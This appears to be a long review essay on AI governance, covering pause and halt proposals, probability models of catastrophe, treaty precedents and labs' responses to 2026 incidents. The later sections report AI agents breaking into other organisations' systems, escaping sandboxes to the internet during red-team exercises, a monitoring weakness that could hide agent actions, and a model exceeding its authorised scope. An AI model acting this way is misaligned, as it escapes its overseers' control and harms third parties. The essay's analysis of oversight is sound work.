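*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* accepts that people need to start early but doubts that ordinary research will produce answers in time. It lists eight kinds of problem that would remain after alignment:

- misuse of AI
- AI that disregards animals
- the welfare of AI systems
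- conflicts that cause vast suffering
- gradual disempowerment
- permanent mass unemployment
- malevolent people in power
- moral error

According to the essay, some similar philosophical problems have seen little progress in 300 years, so much progress in the next ten years is unlikely. Failure on any one of the eight problems could be catastrophic. Even if each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all eight would be only 17 per cent.

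The essay considers four alternatives to working on the problems directly. The first is to research which approach to take, as the essay itself does, but this soon stops being useful because people eventually have to choose. The second is to pause frontier AI development until people know how to solve the problems. The third is to build AI about as capable as humans, then stop and use its help before going further. The fourth is to try to steer an autonomous superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. This raises the difficulties of training AI in philosophy, and someone would still have to persuade developers to use the result.

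On balance the essay prefers a pause, though it doubts whether one is achievable or would help. The case for pausing to work on these problems is in one respect stronger than the case for pausing to solve alignment, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment. They are ignoring the other problems, apart from what the essay calls a weak effort by Anthropic on some of them. But most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so they might not use a pause to work on it. An aligned superintelligence might do better than they would, even if nobody had designed it to.

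Stopping at human-level AI seems to let people get AI's help without losing control of the timing. The essay raises the concern that AI will become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so an intelligence explosion would begin before its help was useful. There is some evidence of a similar imbalance. In November 2026, Redwood Research reported OpenAI's observation that Astra consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance capabilities. Alignment research isn't philosophy, and developers may close the gap, but they can't assume that AI will become able to give useful advice on every subject at the same time.

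Commenters raise several objections. One thinks that most of the listed problems are solvable, apart from moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare, and that getting AI to take animals into account is more a matter of governance. Another expects developers to go straight from human-level AI to superintelligence without pausing, in which case the superintelligence's values would matter most. A third observes that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these questions, but that none has.

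The first of these objections is the most convincing. People can prevent a coup or share out income without settling a 300-year-old argument in ethics. They already have workable proposals for both, and mainly lack the agreement and time to put them into practice. A pause would help with that even if philosophers made no progress. By contrast, the question of AI systems' welfare is itself obscure, and progress on it has been very slow, so a pause would be a bet that people or human-level AI could make faster progress.

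A plan to stop at human-level AI works only if developers stop before an intelligence explosion begins. That would not happen without preparation, so the essay concludes that anyone who favours the plan should start laying the groundwork for the pause today.

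## Can governance be decisive when alignment is only partly solved?

The main objection to the prerequisite claim is that a pause could also give researchers time to solve alignment itself. Governments can stop or delay a dangerous system without knowing how to make it safe. Partial technical progress may then be enough for now, because monitors and sandboxes only have to contain the systems the law permits.

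### A race between success and catastrophe

Imagine that alignment research has a chance *s* of succeeding each year, and that misaligned AI has a chance *h* of causing a final catastrophe. Whichever comes first decides the outcome. With *s* at 5 per cent and *h* at 10 per cent, catastrophe is twice as likely as success in any year, so success comes first one time in three. If both rates stay constant, the general formula for the chance of success is

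*s* / (*s* + *h*).

The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| What governance does | *s* | *h* | Chance that success comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Cuts the danger to a fifth | 5% | 2% | 71% |
| Cuts the danger to a fifth but slows research to 2% | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Cuts both to a fifth | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Cuts the danger to a fifth, but research cannot succeed | 0% | 2% | 0% |

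A law that halves the yearly danger, *h*, improves the odds as much as doubling research progress, *s*. Monitors and other partial methods also lower *h* while the search for a full solution continues.

The prerequisite claim is right about the last row, where research can never succeed. In that case, cutting *h* from 10 to 2 per cent raises the average time to catastrophe from 10 years to 50. The extra 40 years would be worth a great deal to people alive now, but only a ban that permanently cut *h* to zero would prevent catastrophe.

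A pause can also slow the research it is supposed to help. Alignment researchers learn from powerful models, and AI companies pay many of their salaries. A pause improves the odds only if it reduces the danger by a larger proportion than it slows research.

Most halts would also be temporary. If a halt cut *h* to 2 per cent for ten years and *h* then returned to 10, the chance of success coming before catastrophe would rise from 33 to 53 per cent, about half the gain from a permanent halt. Developers might rush ahead afterwards with better chips. But even if catastrophe struck the moment the halt ended, the chance of success would be 36 per cent, slightly higher than with no halt, because research would have had ten fairly safe years. These figures assume that research continued at full speed during the halt. If *s* fell to 2 per cent for those ten years and both rates then returned to their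 earlier levels, the chance of success would rise only to 39 per cent.

The rates probably wouldn't stay constant. The danger is likely to grow as systems become more capable, and research may speed up if AI can do some of it. A halt would be most useful just before the danger rose sharply, if someone could tell when that was.

### Adding up partial successes

The three-pillars model, which assumes that unaligned AGI means doom, counts points instead of years. Humanity needs about 100 points to survive, and they can come from three places:

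- technical alignment, including the ability to tell whether a proposed solution works
- deployment decisions, which depend on whether the people able to release a dangerous system understand the risk and are willing to hold back
- coordination, which determines how much pressure those people are under to release it anyway

Each pillar might supply about a third of the points, or one might supply 90 and the others 5 each. No pillar can safely contribute zero, since developers still have to adopt even a cheap and easy alignment method. Progress on one pillar can also add points to another. A reliable way to tell what an AGI is thinking might be worth 60 points for alignment and another 60 for deployment decisions, because anybody could see whether a system was ready to deploy.

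In one of the model's scenarios, the American government dominates AI and shuts down every competing project. Its own project could release an AGI but holds it back for a decade. The researchers have no way to align the system or test whether it is aligned, and public pressure grows. Eventually the head of the laboratory persuades himself that the AGI is safe and releases it, and everyone dies.

In another scenario, hardly anyone is working on the right technical problem, and the United States and China can't agree on a treaty. But both governments take the danger seriously, and the leaders of their projects can tell a real solution from a false one. Each country knows that either could destroy the world by releasing its AGI, so neither releases it. After 50 years, scientists learn to emulate human minds on computers, the emulated minds solve alignment, and the United States releases an aligned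 AGI.

The stand-off lasts 50 years, while the American restraint lasts 10. If researchers had a 2 per cent chance of finding a solution each year, they would have an 18 per cent chance of finding one within 10 years and a 64 per cent chance within 50. The leaders' ability to recognise a false solution matters just as much, because without it the extra 40 years would only delay the same mistake. Governance can therefore succeed with little technical progress at the start, but it needs enough technical knowledge to show that a system isn't ready.

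The American monopoly also looks like stronger governance than the stand-off, but it depends on one government's judgement. In a variant of that scenario, a new president believes that an AGI will be safe if people are nice to it during training and orders the most compliant laboratory to build one.

The fixed target of 100 points is the model's least convincing feature. If people could control the first one or two generations of AGI, those systems might help with alignment research, or strengthen computer security so that only a much more capable system could take over. The deadline for a full solution would then be later. But an early system might also do enough damage to weaken governments' ability to respond, which would make the deadline earlier.

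### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of those premises must be false. They identify four main ways this could happen.

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
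- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Alignment here is a weaker requirement than in Christiano's definition, because an AI that ignored people and left to explore space would count as aligned. The time frame is a few thousand years, which makes every story harder to sustain. But survival includes a future in which AI systems hold political power and leave people free in their private lives.

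Humanity needs only one of the four to work, so the chance of doom is the chance that all four fail. That is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances is 50 per cent, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of doom for several imaginary people.

| Chance that each story works if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
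|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

They conclude that it is hard to justify a figure below about 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance still has to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent to stay under that figure.

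Governance can reduce the risk in this model without any progress on alignment. If the ban fan's chance of a ban rose from 30 to 40 per cent, the chance of doom would fall from about 48 to 41 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of alignment instead would reduce it to about 42 per cent. For the alignment fan, adding ten points to the chance of alignment would cut the risk from 21.6 to 17.3 per cent, while adding them to the chance of a ban would cut it to 18.9 per cent. In both cases, the ten points reduce the risk more when added to whichever of the two is already more likely to succeed.

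Any one success is enough here, so it makes sense to strengthen the most promising route, whereas raising the lower chance helped more when alignment and good governance both had to succeed and we multiplied *a* by *g*. Much of the dispute over priorities depends on which of these situations people think they are in. A ban and alignment are alternatives if the aim is to survive, but a good future with powerful AI needs both alignment and good governance.

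Leonard Dung argued that Cappelen and colleagues might have missed some ways to survive, so their method gives only an upper limit on the risk. In a world with many superintelligent systems, the aligned ones might restrain the others. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this possibility as a fifth survival story but doubt that their estimates are much too high. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party, where a few common excuses cover most of the reasons for staying away. The comparison seems too generous to their method, because people have long experience of parties but none of superintelligence. If the fifth story had a 20 per cent chance of working after the others failed, the alignment fan's risk estimate would fall from 21.6 to 17.3 per cent.

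Another critic, Rory Svarc, pointed out that countries have conflicting goals without inevitably destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between countries relies partly on deterrence, and people may be unable to deter vastly more powerful AI systems. They add that their argument requires only a substantial chance that alignment fails.

### Would an accident lead to a ban?

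A ban depends least on alignment research, but it faces three political obstacles. Governments do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, governments and companies want AI's benefits, and each fears that its rivals would carry on. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that reflection and debate, persuasion by AI systems, or an accident might overcome these obstacles by changing people's minds.

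An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and nobody can blame it on a fault that engineers could easily correct. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant injured nobody, yet it made reactors much harder to build in the United States, where only a few have entered service in recent decades. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year without any ban on cars. OpenAI responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face partly by adding monitoring. Such fixes may be sensible, but they also make a ban seem unnecessary.

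Cappelen and colleagues argue that preventing small AI accidents can make a larger one more likely. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system just before it destroys a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, further research might have been banned in time.

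They recommend that safety researchers also prepare to turn any accident into support for a ban, which they call accident leveraging. They say they don't support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. Anyone convinced by this recommendation has some reason to prefer liability after an accident to licences that might prevent one.

The argument is weak because the safeguard's benefit is fairly clear, while nobody knows how much a particular accident would raise the chance of a worldwide ban. A publicised near miss might raise it as much without harming anyone, so the argument supports strict incident reporting better than it supports weaker safeguards.

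Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, see ethical and practical problems with relying on accidents. They propose using unrest over lost jobs instead, and argue that widespread automation could mobilise labour movements around the world behind an enforceable ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that resistance to automation has usually only delayed it, with one lasting exception in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest also tends to stay within borders, so angry workers in America would have little influence on Chinese policy. AI becomes harder to ban as the economy comes to depend on it.

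That last point also affects when to act. Kate Vredenburgh, another critic, noted that if the danger builds gradually, no single year of progress may seem alarming enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but answer that each year's decision should account for how much harder it makes a later ban.

### MIRI's case for a halt

Barnett and Scher, researchers at MIRI, want governments to prepare for a halt to dangerous AI work before an accident forces them to improvise. They call the technical, legal and institutional means to stop this work worldwide an "Off Switch", and the decision to use it a "Halt". They accept that a halt lacks enough political support now, so they mainly ask countries to preserve the option. People who doubt that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe could still want an off switch, for instance to stop terrorists from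 using a dangerous model.

They compare four possible futures and rate each for four kinds of risk.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to reach superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
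| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by people who favour the first option, and they apply to a halt that countries have already imposed. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of imposing one as a separate drawback. The sabotage scenario resembles the 50-year stand-off in the three-pillars model. It would be stable only if each country could see what its rivals were building and disable it before it gave them a decisive advantage.

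A halt could have three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. They would then impose a pause of months or years while they negotiated something more durable. Finally, a moratorium would last as long as researchers needed, possibly decades. Countries could keep using low-risk AI, such as narrow systems for medical research, and might allow one closely monitored international project to continue. They would lift the moratorium when there was justified confidence that further development wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

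The moratorium would have to cover research as well as chips. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed every year, a system that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 30 in ten years, and inspectors would be unlikely to find them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a treaty that restricts both dangerous research and the scale of training. The United States and China would lead the coalition and verify each other's compliance, since neither trusts the other.

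In terms of the race model, MIRI is betting that a halt would reduce *h* by much more than it would reduce *s*. The bet looks good if alignment mostly needs patient theoretical work, and worse if researchers can learn what they need only from systems that the moratorium forbids. The proposed international project would let researchers study such systems, but it would bring back some of the danger.

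### Enforcement, tyranny and acting alone

A country that broke the moratorium might gain a great deal before anyone stopped it. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a treaty enforced by military action if necessary (recounted in Prindle Institute, 2023). A threat of force might deter small countries, but using force against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that the moratorium is supposed to prevent. An agreement between great powers would have to rest mainly on each side's belief that the treaty made it safer.

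That belief would have to survive changes of government. Barnett and Scher say a halt would need to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 after a new president took office. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, use nuclear arms control as a model. Countries created the main parts of nuclear arms control through separate treaties, from the 1956 agreement on an inspection agency to the 1991 START agreement on cutting arsenals. START alone took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Developers might build superintelligence in less time than that, which strengthens the case for starting early but also makes success less likely.

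Others worry more about the people who would enforce AI controls than about those who would evade them. Around the time of the 2025 AI summit in France, Brendan McCord wrote that strict controls and pauses would "forfeit progress while inviting tyranny". Barnett and Scher acknowledge that central control of computing power poses a major risk of authoritarian rule, but they see no safe route to superintelligence without some coordinated control. They think an agreement with the same obligations for every country would be safer than a halt that one country imposed after winning the race.

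The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much a halt could raise the risk of tyranny before it did more harm than good. If a permanent halt raised *a*, the chance that alignment succeeds, from 33 to 71 per cent, the overall chance of a good outcome would improve unless *g* fell from 50 to below about 23 per cent. That margin is fairly wide, but it disappears if a lasting tyranny would be much worse than extinction, or if the halt did little to help research.

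A country or bloc acting alone would achieve less. Cappelen and colleagues expect that a ban only in Europe would barely reduce the danger, because the United States and China would continue. An American halt would matter more while American companies were ahead. If American projects accounted for two-thirds of a 10 per cent yearly danger, stopping them would raise the chance that success comes before disaster from 33 to 60 per cent. That chance would fall to 43 per cent once foreign projects had become as dangerous as the American ones had been. Barnett and Scher expect a halt by one country to be unstable. They see it as a way to gain time for negotiations and to show, through a real sacrifice, that the United States takes the risk seriously.

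### Would the job ever end?

The restrictions in these proposals are all meant to be lifted once alignment succeeds. According to another argument for governance, that point will never come, and AI safety is a permanent task for institutions.

The argument is that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will control the technology or it will spread. Spread is more likely, because powerful technologies have usually spread and power is hard to monopolise. In the 1940s, nuclear weapons could have given one country control of the world, but none took it. Once many groups have powerful AI, some of them will almost certainly be malicious or reckless. Alignment would then keep people safe only if everyone in charge of an AI system was responsible and the systems' effects on society as a whole caused no catastrophe.

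The world is still in danger of nuclear war, even though engineers have more or less solved nuclear technology's equivalent of alignment. Reactors reliably produce electricity, and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. On this argument, the priorities are expert staff in government, openness and accountability in companies, and preparation for disasters. Großmann also warns against waiting for a solution to alignment.

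In the race model, this means that *h* never falls to zero, even after alignment succeeds. A constant yearly risk of 1 per cent would eventually make catastrophe almost certain. If institutions instead halved the risk every ten years, the total chance of catastrophe would be only about 18 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues use the first calculation to argue against oversight, since small risks will add up over thousands of years. The second shows that safety never has to be perfect, as long as institutions keep improving it fast enough. Institutions would also have to keep up with more capable AI, which Cappelen and colleagues expect to produce repeated periods of greater danger.

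The argument is less convincing as a reason to play down technical work. It relies on the claim that people following the best safety practices of their time would be very unlikely to cause an AI catastrophe. This assumes that those practices are good enough, which developers themselves don't claim for superintelligence. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses need engineers who design better containment, managers who make staff use it, and officials who can forbid experiments that are too risky even with it. Containment is still worth improving even though some laboratories ignore the best available.

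Aligned AI might also change the institutions. If it became much better than people at negotiating and designing rules, the hardest period might last a few decades instead of forever. Human institutions would remain responsible for those decades, when they could still affect the outcome.

### Can rules speed up technical solutions?

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments restricted a dangerous technology while companies were still developing safe replacements. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which set up cooperation on research but required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, shortly before scientists confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. It required industrial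 countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the rules, and industrial countries had to stop almost all production by 1996.

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) attributes the treaty's success to a combination of binding commitments, regular reporting, incentives and penalties. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, while poorer members got more time and, later, money to help them comply. By the early 1990s the treaty covered so much of the world economy that staying out had become expensive, according to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026).

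People disagree about whether the technical solution came before regulation. On one account, DuPont, the largest producer, supported regulation only after it had found substitutes, because it was well placed to sell them. *Lessons from Ozone* stresses instead that DuPont had spent years calling alternatives impossible and announced workable ones shortly after the signing. The change was less sudden than that suggests, since DuPont had worked on substitutes in the 1970s and said in 1986 that it could have them in about five years if there was a market. Its chemists knew roughly what to make, but the company had little reason to pay for developing it until rules on CFCs were likely.

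In an early version of *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua measured the treaty's effect on research by comparing CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. After the signing, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent and scientific articles by 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. In the published version, Dugoua (2025) argues that agreements can help to solve global problems, even though game theory predicts that countries sign them only when the costs are low. She also disputes the common claim that substitutes were readily available before the treaty. The fivefold increase in patents is good evidence that a binding rule can direct research towards a solution, though it doesn't mean that useful knowledge grew by the same amount.

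An AI rule with a much smaller effect could still matter. In the race model, raising *s* from 5 to 10 per cent and lowering *h* from 10 to 5 per cent would double the chance that success comes first, from 33 to 67 per cent.

To have that effect, the rule would need to reward success. The CFC ban created a market for substitutes, because a company that stopped making CFCs could sell a different chemical to the same customers. A halt to all frontier AI would create no such market, and governments or charities would have to pay for most of the alignment research. A law that allowed a powerful system only if its developer could show it was safe would be closer to the CFC ban, because it would give each developer a reason to work out how to show that. But regulators don't yet have a standard of evidence for such a law.

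Barnett and Scher cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, but argue that most technologies countries have agreed to restrict offered only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before its development has to stop. They add that monitoring would be harder because the same data centres can do both harmless and dangerous work.

The ozone layer could also withstand some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer continued to recover. With superintelligence, one successful violation might cause a catastrophe.

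Chemists could also test whether a substitute destroyed ozone before anyone sold it in large quantities. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which passed that test but are strong greenhouse gases, some thousands of times more warming than carbon dioxide per molecule. In 2016, 29 years after the original treaty, governments agreed to phase them down. Regulators who approved the wrong standard for superintelligence might not get a chance to amend it.

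## What has governance achieved while alignment is unsolved?

Countries have no agreement on AI like the Montreal Protocol. The best evidence so far of what can restrain an AI developer is the response to events in 2026, when AI agents broke into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks.

A rule, commitment or institution has achieved something if a developer changed what it did, gave something up to do so, and probably would not have made the change otherwise. A safety plan that describes what staff already do changes nothing, and a precaution that requires no sacrifice is little evidence of what a company would do under pressure. The third condition is the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the rule. It helps to ask whether the developer had its own reasons to act, and whether it acted before or after something went wrong.

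### The pauses

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its closed training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Over the next ten weeks OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed several kinds of work.

| Decision | When | What prompted it | What resumed |
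|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From about 20 July | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Some runs under tighter controls; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | The same attack, and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerous in cyberattacks | Training, with wider monitoring |
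| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same two concerns | The run itself; some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
| Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Training in the paused environments |
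| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | Both, with internet access barred |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research environments came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a company spends €1 billion running models under such a system, monitoring them costs roughly another €200 million.

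It is less clear that governance caused the first shutdown. OpenAI's agents had got into its own systems as well as another company's, and almost any business would cut off access after that, even without a regulator telling it to.

The later measures went further than an emergency required. OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, so the delays should have slowed that work less than the rest.

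Monitoring of this kind wasn't new. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by the company's later tests, the safeguards it already used in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not applied the same protection to all its internal work. If the report is right, the attack was partly a failure of company rules, which OpenAI could correct without solving alignment.

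In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Six months later, its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described pausing some training over the summer anyway. The incidents therefore seem to have mattered more than the commitment. The pause did not stop new products, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post appeared.

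### How the September pause ended

During its 11-day training pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their research environments. Some escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its means of shutting systems down. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

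OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

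So OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. It had stated in September that it would slow or stop work on "systems we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", a promise that leaves the judgement to the company. The pause did change its conduct, most lastingly through a ban on internet access during training, which makes some kinds of training harder and which a company in a hurry would prefer to avoid.

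### One limited release and one cancelled one

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that a company rule can matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra did, making it the first model to receive that rating.

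Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In tests that used tricks to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to follow this with a programme for defenders. It warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

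Some of this would have happened without the framework, because no company wants its product to be known for hacking hospitals. But OpenAI had defined the threshold before it had a model that crossed it, and managers who wanted to sell Astra without restrictions would have had to explain why the definition didn't apply. The framework probably affected how long the company waited and how much it withheld.

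The Critical rating did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the general release began on 3 September, two days after the rating, and that about a week later Astra was available in the company's workplace and coding products and to outside developers. The threshold requires stronger safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are strong enough, and it declared Astra safe to release in the same announcement that gave the rating.

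OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. By 28 September it had shelved the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It gave up a finished product before any customer could be harmed. A commercial motive is also plausible, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision did not end the line of development.

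### The calls to slow down

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

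Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's steps without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. But three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

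The promise on evaluators has had some effect, and OpenAI signed its first agreements in November. Giving outsiders access takes staff time, reduces a company's secrecy, and may lead to embarrassing findings. OpenAI made its promise soon after Anthropic did, which suggests that one company's public commitment can influence a rival. But METR and Redwood had already carried out their pilot review at OpenAI, so OpenAI might have taken a similar step anyway.

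Coordination on pace has made much less progress. Amodei's essay has not visibly delayed a model, even at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. The company launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 later in the year. These releases don't necessarily contradict the essay, because he was calling for companies to slow down together, and in Gan's model restraint by one laboratory achieved far less than a common rule.

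### Powers on paper and powers used

Governments had acquired considerable legal power over AI developers by the end of 2026, but had used little of it.

| Authority | Power on paper | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Requests for information, including to OpenAI and Anthropic |
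| New York State | Require registration, safety frameworks and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million and then $3 million | A registration portal and a new enforcement unit; the law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | None, because it is voluntary | A meeting that set the first deadlines |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Enforce existing law on unfair or deceptive practices | An investigation of several AI companies |
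| US–China dialogue | None over developers | A planned alert channel and a statement on military AI |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

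Requests of this kind precede formal proceedings. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Act also allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests.

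In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies under scrutiny. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she also said a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. By then OpenAI had been selling Astra for a month, and the model had the company's highest danger rating for cybersecurity.

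The investigation could fail on a legal question. The agents that attacked other organisations were being tested at the time, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the dispute.

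Even if courts accept the Commission's interpretation, it would have authority over a model in testing only once the model escaped. It could then fine a careless developer, and the prospect of a fine might make others more careful, but it could not inspect the test environment beforehand. So far the companies have had to answer questions they might otherwise have ignored, which is a small change. The requests about training data may lead to a larger change if companies publish their summaries, though that would mainly help copyright holders.

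New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes closer to regulating the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state. Large developers will have to send regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, quarterly under current guidance, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like the Illinois law, it places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

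The state has created an office to run the scheme and a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the centre's initial backing at $55 million. The centre could give officials some of the expertise they need to question a developer's evidence. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, compared with 15 days in California. None of these duties was in force during 2026, so the Act could have influenced decisions that year only if companies were preparing for it. The maximum penalty for a first violation is trivial compared with the cost of pausing a large training run.

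### The White House accord

The federal government chose to persuade companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the approach as an alternative to regulation.

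Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, which was Amodei's second concern.

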